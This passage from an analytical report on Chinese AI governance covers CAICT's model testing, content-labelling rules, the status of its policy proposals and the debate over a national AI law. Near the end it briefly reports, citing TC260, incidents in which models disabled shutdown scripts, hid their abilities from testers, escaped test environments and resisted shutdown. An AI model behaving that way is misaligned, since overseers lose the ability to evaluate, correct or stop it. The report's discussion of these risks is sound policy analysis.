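CAICT's tests still cover content control, however. With Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. CAICT observes that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to malicious use and the risks of the most advanced models.

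The same 2025 report also proposes a way to rank risks, which the blue paper lacked, based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over a very advanced AI ranks as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends monitoring this risk, and in February 2026 it extended its benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

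### Adviser and tester

CAICT now advises the industry ministry, manages the alliance that brings companies together, and tests those companies' models. For the 2026 evaluations, it invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT.

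This arrangement has practical advantages. Seeing models fail first-hand can help a tester give a ministry better advice, and Ding credits the alliance with getting companies to take part. But a tester that relies on companies to volunteer has a reason not to embarrass them. CAICT has kept most of its reported results anonymous, so a hospital choosing a model could learn that some Chinese models are unsafe, but not which ones.

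CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk in the coding results and named the developers, which shows that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings. But the models were open-source, so CAICT could download them without the developers' cooperation. The results are weaker evidence of how it would treat a company whose cooperation it needed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, has a similar but more serious problem, because it builds advanced models as well as evaluating them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. CAICT's benchmark likewise has no announced role in the CAC's decisions. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC used outside agencies to test models, but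 Bit Wise could not identify the agencies. If CAICT were one of them, its dual role would matter much more, because a poor test result could keep a product off the market.

### Tracing content

Filing and assessment deal with a model, while tracing starts from a piece of text, an image or a recording. An investigator may want to know whether a model generated it and, if so, which one. CAICT says the investigator can look for an implicit label embedded by the provider, or for statistical or physical signs in the content itself.

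An implicit label is a change that people cannot perceive but software can read. Alibaba added hidden watermarks to pictures from its image generator. In its Qwen chatbot and DingTalk office software, it used a version that survives screenshots. Meta and the French research institute INRIA developed Stable Signature, which embeds a watermark as a model generates an image. CAICT reports that the mark survives cropping, compression and colour changes.

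CAICT identifies three weaknesses in these labels:

- They work mainly for pictures and video. Text is harder to mark, partly because a sentence has far fewer details that a program can alter unnoticed.
- Providers had no common format. Some used long strings of characters, and others used identifiers that a platform generated at random or users chose themselves.
- The provider controls the data in the label. In CAICT's account, investigators could therefore trace content to the user but not to the provider.

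Detection from the content alone does not need the provider's help, but it is less certain. CAICT cites OpenAI's text classifier, which identified only 26 per cent of AI-written text. CAICT doesn't say how often the classifier wrongly flagged human writing, which would matter just as much to a student accused of cheating. It also cites Intel's FakeCatcher, which looks for signs of blood flow in a face and which Intel says is 96 per cent accurate on fake videos. The two figures are different measures for different media, so they can't be compared directly. CAICT adds that detectors must cope with a huge volume of varied content from many products that do not share data.

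### The labelling rules of 2025

Regulators responded mainly by strengthening labelling. TC260 had already published a practice guide in August 2023 on visible and hidden marks for text, images, audio and video. The Measures for the Identification of Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence, issued in March 2025, made labelling a detailed legal duty. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the issuing bodies included the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025.

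The rules require the service that generates content to add a label that people can notice, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. The implicit label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The platform that hosts the content must check the metadata and tell viewers whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

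This addresses two of CAICT's complaints, because it sets a common minimum for what a label contains and connects the content to its provider. It does less for text, since copying a paragraph out of a chatbot loses the file's metadata. Taking a screenshot of a picture also loses it. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks inside the content, which are harder to lose. Without metadata, a platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on the kind of detection that CAICT found unreliable.

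Evidence on compliance comes mostly from enforcement. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, the cyberspace authorities announced strict action in February 2026 against false information that accounts had spread without AI labels. The July issue reports that in the first phase of a wider campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. In its summary, Merits & Tree does not say how many of these cases involved missing labels, and the share of AI content that carries a label cannot be calculated from these totals.

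The 14,000 figure is also more than six times the 2,200 services and applications that had completed generative AI filing or local registration by the end of October. The categories may not match, since a "product" in the campaign could be a small tool inside a larger app. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the market regulators have to police is neither filed nor registered.

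## What became of the recommendations, and how outsiders read the report

The last chapter of the blue paper gives CAICT's advice, under five headings, on what China should do next. It sets no deadlines and names no department to carry out the advice, so progress has to be judged by what the legislature, the State Council and the ministries have done since. The table shows where the eight main proposals stood in late 2026.

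| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| National AI law | Not passed; officials are still researching and drafting |
| Copyright exception for text and data mining | The Copyright Law is not on the legislature's 2026 plan; the State Council is preparing to revise the implementing rules |
| Sandbox trials in media, education and medicine | National documents support sandboxes in general |
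| Graded list of models | Official guidance grades risks by use, capability and scale |
| National testing platform | A centre under the industry ministry began building a benchmark in July 2026 |
| Accredited outside testers | Outside centres may carry out ethics reviews; the State Council wants better rules on testing and certification |
| Reduced liability for compliant companies | Official guidance favours room for error; scholars still call liability a gap in the law |
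| Intergovernmental advisory body | China ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2026 |

### Testing, trials and liability

On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a tiered system. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models. Public chatbots must already be filed with the CAC and accepted before launch, so new tests would add most if they covered dangers that filing can miss, such as help with cyberattacks.

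Two weeks later, a research centre led by the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover 31 risks and combine automated attacks and stress tests with human oversight. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standardised testing platform. CAICT, which is under the same ministry, had released its own benchmark more than two years earlier. In 2023 CAICT had complained that China had too many evaluation standards, and a second benchmark will add to them unless the two bodies combine their work.

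The closest match to CAICT's accredited testers is in ethics review. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The measures also let these organisations send reviews to outside service centres. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, which a centre may carry out if it didn't do the first. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that CAICT plans to help write standards for the centres and for reviewers' skills, and may set up a centre itself. But these reviewers examine projects before they proceed, whereas CAICT's 2023 proposal was for organisations that test models and have their qualifications checked every year.

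Supervised trials also have high-level support. An essay in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the plan calls for both "sandbox regulation" and "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also recommends sandboxes in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). These endorsements are general, whereas CAICT wanted trials in newsrooms, schools and hospitals whose results would help regulators grade models.

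TC260 has gone further than the blue paper on grading by naming criteria. It would grade a system's risk by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and its scale of use. A medical adviser and a joke generator built on the same model could therefore receive different grades. This approach makes sense for regulating products, but it differs from CAICT's proposal, which was a list of graded models.

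CAICT proposed adding text and data mining to the "fair uses" that need no permission from the copyright owner. The State Council's 2026 agenda includes preparatory work on revising the rules that implement the Copyright Law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The law allows administrative regulations to add fair uses, so this revision could create the exception without an amendment to the law itself, though it may deal with other matters.

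The proposal on liability depends even more on legislation. TC260's framework favours giving new technology room to make and correct mistakes, but it is not binding and cannot excuse a company from a legal duty. In July 2026, two legal scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) still listed the allocation of liability among the critical gaps in Chinese law. A company deciding whether to report its own failures would want a firmer promise of leniency than guidelines can provide.

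The international proposal has had a more definite result. CAICT recommended an intergovernmental agency to discuss AI's economic and social effects, assess its risks and compare ways of governing it. On 6 November 2026, Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement on establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). TC260 already describes the organisation as an authoritative and open platform for coordinating rules and technical standards. It could become the kind of body CAICT recommended, but ratification alone does not show that it will assess risks.

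### The AI law

In November 2023, CAICT also urged China to press on with an AI law covering industrial development, ethics and absolute limits. The State Council had already announced such a law that June, so the request was hardly bold. In April 2024, the law firm Akin Gump, in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), expected the State Council to submit a draft to the legislature that year. By 2025 the law was only a preliminary item on the legislature's plan, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

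The plan for 2026 is vaguer still. In *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws, lists fifteen bills already under review, nineteen due for a first reading, and a third group of preparatory projects. AI appears near the end of the third group. The committee lists a telecommunications law there by name, but mentions AI only as one of several areas for "legislative projects", along with taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. Officials are to research and draft these projects, and the committee will review them if circumstances allow.

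The legal directory Chambers describes this as a turn away from a standalone law and towards promoting AI within the existing legal system. Lawmakers have been adding AI to other laws. In *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (October 2025), Cao reported that the legislature's spokesman had presented an amendment to that law as a response to the new challenges of AI. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which reached lawmakers in August 2026, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Wuhan had let Baidu run driverless taxis four years earlier, without a national law on liability.

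The State Council changed its language in May 2026, promising in its agenda to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation. A vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated the promise on 27 May at a press conference covered by the state broadcaster CCTV. This was firmer than the legislature's commitment in March, when its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI-related legislation (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research*, 2026). But Wu gave no date for a bill, and he also praised "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking (小快灵) as a way to respond quickly. None of the laws the Standing Committee adopted on 6 November was an AI law.

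### One law or many

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks this delay is a mistake. In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhou argues that China relies on a patchwork of lofty principles, rules for particular sectors and low-ranking administrative regulations. Zhou says enforcement is weak, departments coordinate poorly, and it is often unclear who has authority. Zhou wants comprehensive legislation early, rather than after AI has developed, because Zhou considers AI's risks systemic. Zhou also believes such a law would give China more influence over international rules.

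The law Zhou wants would cover an AI system from design and training to retirement. It would promote development, prevent harm, and stop governments and companies from using AI to extend their power improperly. Zhou later calls for a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or use of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

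The complaint about weak enforcement has some basis in Chinese law. A ministry's own rules can create only limited penalties, and the final Interim Measures dropped the fines that the draft had included. The safety valve would also fill a gap, because the Interim Measures don't cover models that a company has not offered to the public, so they give the CAC little power to stop a dangerous training run before release.

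In the China Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same institute as Zhou, and Dai Xin of Peking University argue for separate rules. They say industries face such different risks that one law would be too general to help much. They want China to regulate specific problems first, learn from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes, and pass a comprehensive law once conditions are right. Concordia AI reports that two articles in state media in April 2026 went further, arguing that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

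This is essentially the argument for agile governance, and the rules on AI companions give it some support. Regulators could address emotional dependence and protecting minors in detail, and narrow the draft after consultation without reopening the rules for every other kind of AI. But those rules came late, so separate regulation does not guarantee speed. It can also leave gaps between departments, which CAICT recognised when it called for joint enforcement and shared information.

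Zhi and Dai concede part of Zhou's case. They want China to eventually move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation, to give the rules more authority and make them easier to enforce. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Zhou wants the law before the risks grow, while Zhi and Dai set out a programme of legal work for the next three to five years.

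In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University published a compromise, a 13-page "AI Basic Law". Two earlier expert drafts, one of them led by Zhou, were each about 30 pages long. The Nanjing proposal lists prohibited uses and high-risk activities, gives different duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, and leaves the details to regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier argued for a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector.

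A short law of this kind addresses the objection about rigidity better than Zhou's opponents recognize, because the legislature could settle who has authority and what companies may never do while regulators kept the power to revise test methods and thresholds. It would not by itself fix weak enforcement, which also depends on staff, expertise and political will. The blue paper is compatible with this approach, since CAICT recommended both an AI law and flexible rules. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

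### How far the paper influenced policy

Several later documents resemble the blue paper. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised agile governance and easier filing. Guidelines on using large models in government, issued in October 2025, provide for their own adjustment. TC260 published versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the latest includes a principle called "risk-oriented and agile governance". It also assigns roles to government regulation, industry self-discipline and supervision by society, which is very close to CAICT's formula.

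The framework is one of the better examples of agile governance in practice. In a CCTV interview, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described its yearly revisions as "small steps at a fast pace". The first version focused on risks within AI systems and in their use. The second gave more attention to wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, and the third deals separately with AI agents and robots. Officials appear to have revised their account of the risks in response to new evidence, as TC260 also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

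The framework is still only guidance, which TC260 can update more easily than a department can amend a binding rule. It may still matter in practice, since Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against.

None of this proves that the blue paper influenced the officials. A national expert committee on AI had listed agile governance among its principles in 2019. Its chair was Xue Lan, whose work CAICT cites. The party and government guidance on science ethics also used the term "agile governance" in 2022. The CAC and TC260 could have taken it from either source, or from the same international discussions that CAICT drew on. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote the latest framework under the CAC's guidance. Both specialist bodies the article names among the participants are linked to the CAC.

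The evidence for the blue paper's influence would be much stronger if regulators adopted one of its more distinctive ideas, for example by publishing a list of models graded through sandbox trials. So far, the ideas that have spread furthest are ones that CAICT shared with many others.

CAICT's influence is easier to see in its other work. It is helping to write the standards that will provide much of the practical detail for the 2026 ethics measures, in a field where its own ministry took the lead. Through these standards, CAICT can put its ideas into practice directly, without relying on people having read the blue paper.

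### Readers outside China

There is little outside discussion of the blue paper itself. Jeffrey Ding published the translation of its last two chapters on 4 December 2023, and Concordia AI commented on the report in its newsletter two days later. Ding's version left out the opening chapters, including the one on risks, and condensed a long passage on American assessments.

The 2024 study *Chinese AISI Counterparts* focuses instead on the risks, including sexist stereotypes, cyberattacks, harm to human dignity, widening inequality and loss of human control over AI. It notes that "control" in Chinese policy documents sometimes means the government's control over how people develop and use AI. In the blue paper, the study adds, the word must at least include human control over AI itself, because the paper cites researchers' warnings that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and become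 the dominant force on Earth.

This reading is accurate, but it could make loss of control seem more central to the blue paper than it is. The study's purpose was to identify Chinese institutions that foreign AI safety institutes could work with, so a shared concern was worth highlighting. CAICT cites the warning as one risk among about a dozen, and the paper's last chapter has no recommendation specifically on loss of control. The closest proposals are for general model testing and international research.

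In November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low risk, below leaks from chatbots in some industries. It considered these leaks less severe but already likely. The blue paper did not rank its risks, so the 2025 ranking does not show that CAICT had become less worried since 2023. AI Safety in China described as more surprising the 2025 report's omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously called important.

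The ranking may already need revision, because CAICT's method takes likelihood into account and behaviour it had considered a distant prospect has appeared in limited form. In September 2026 TC260 warned that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself, and it cites incidents in which models resisted shutdown or escaped a test environment.
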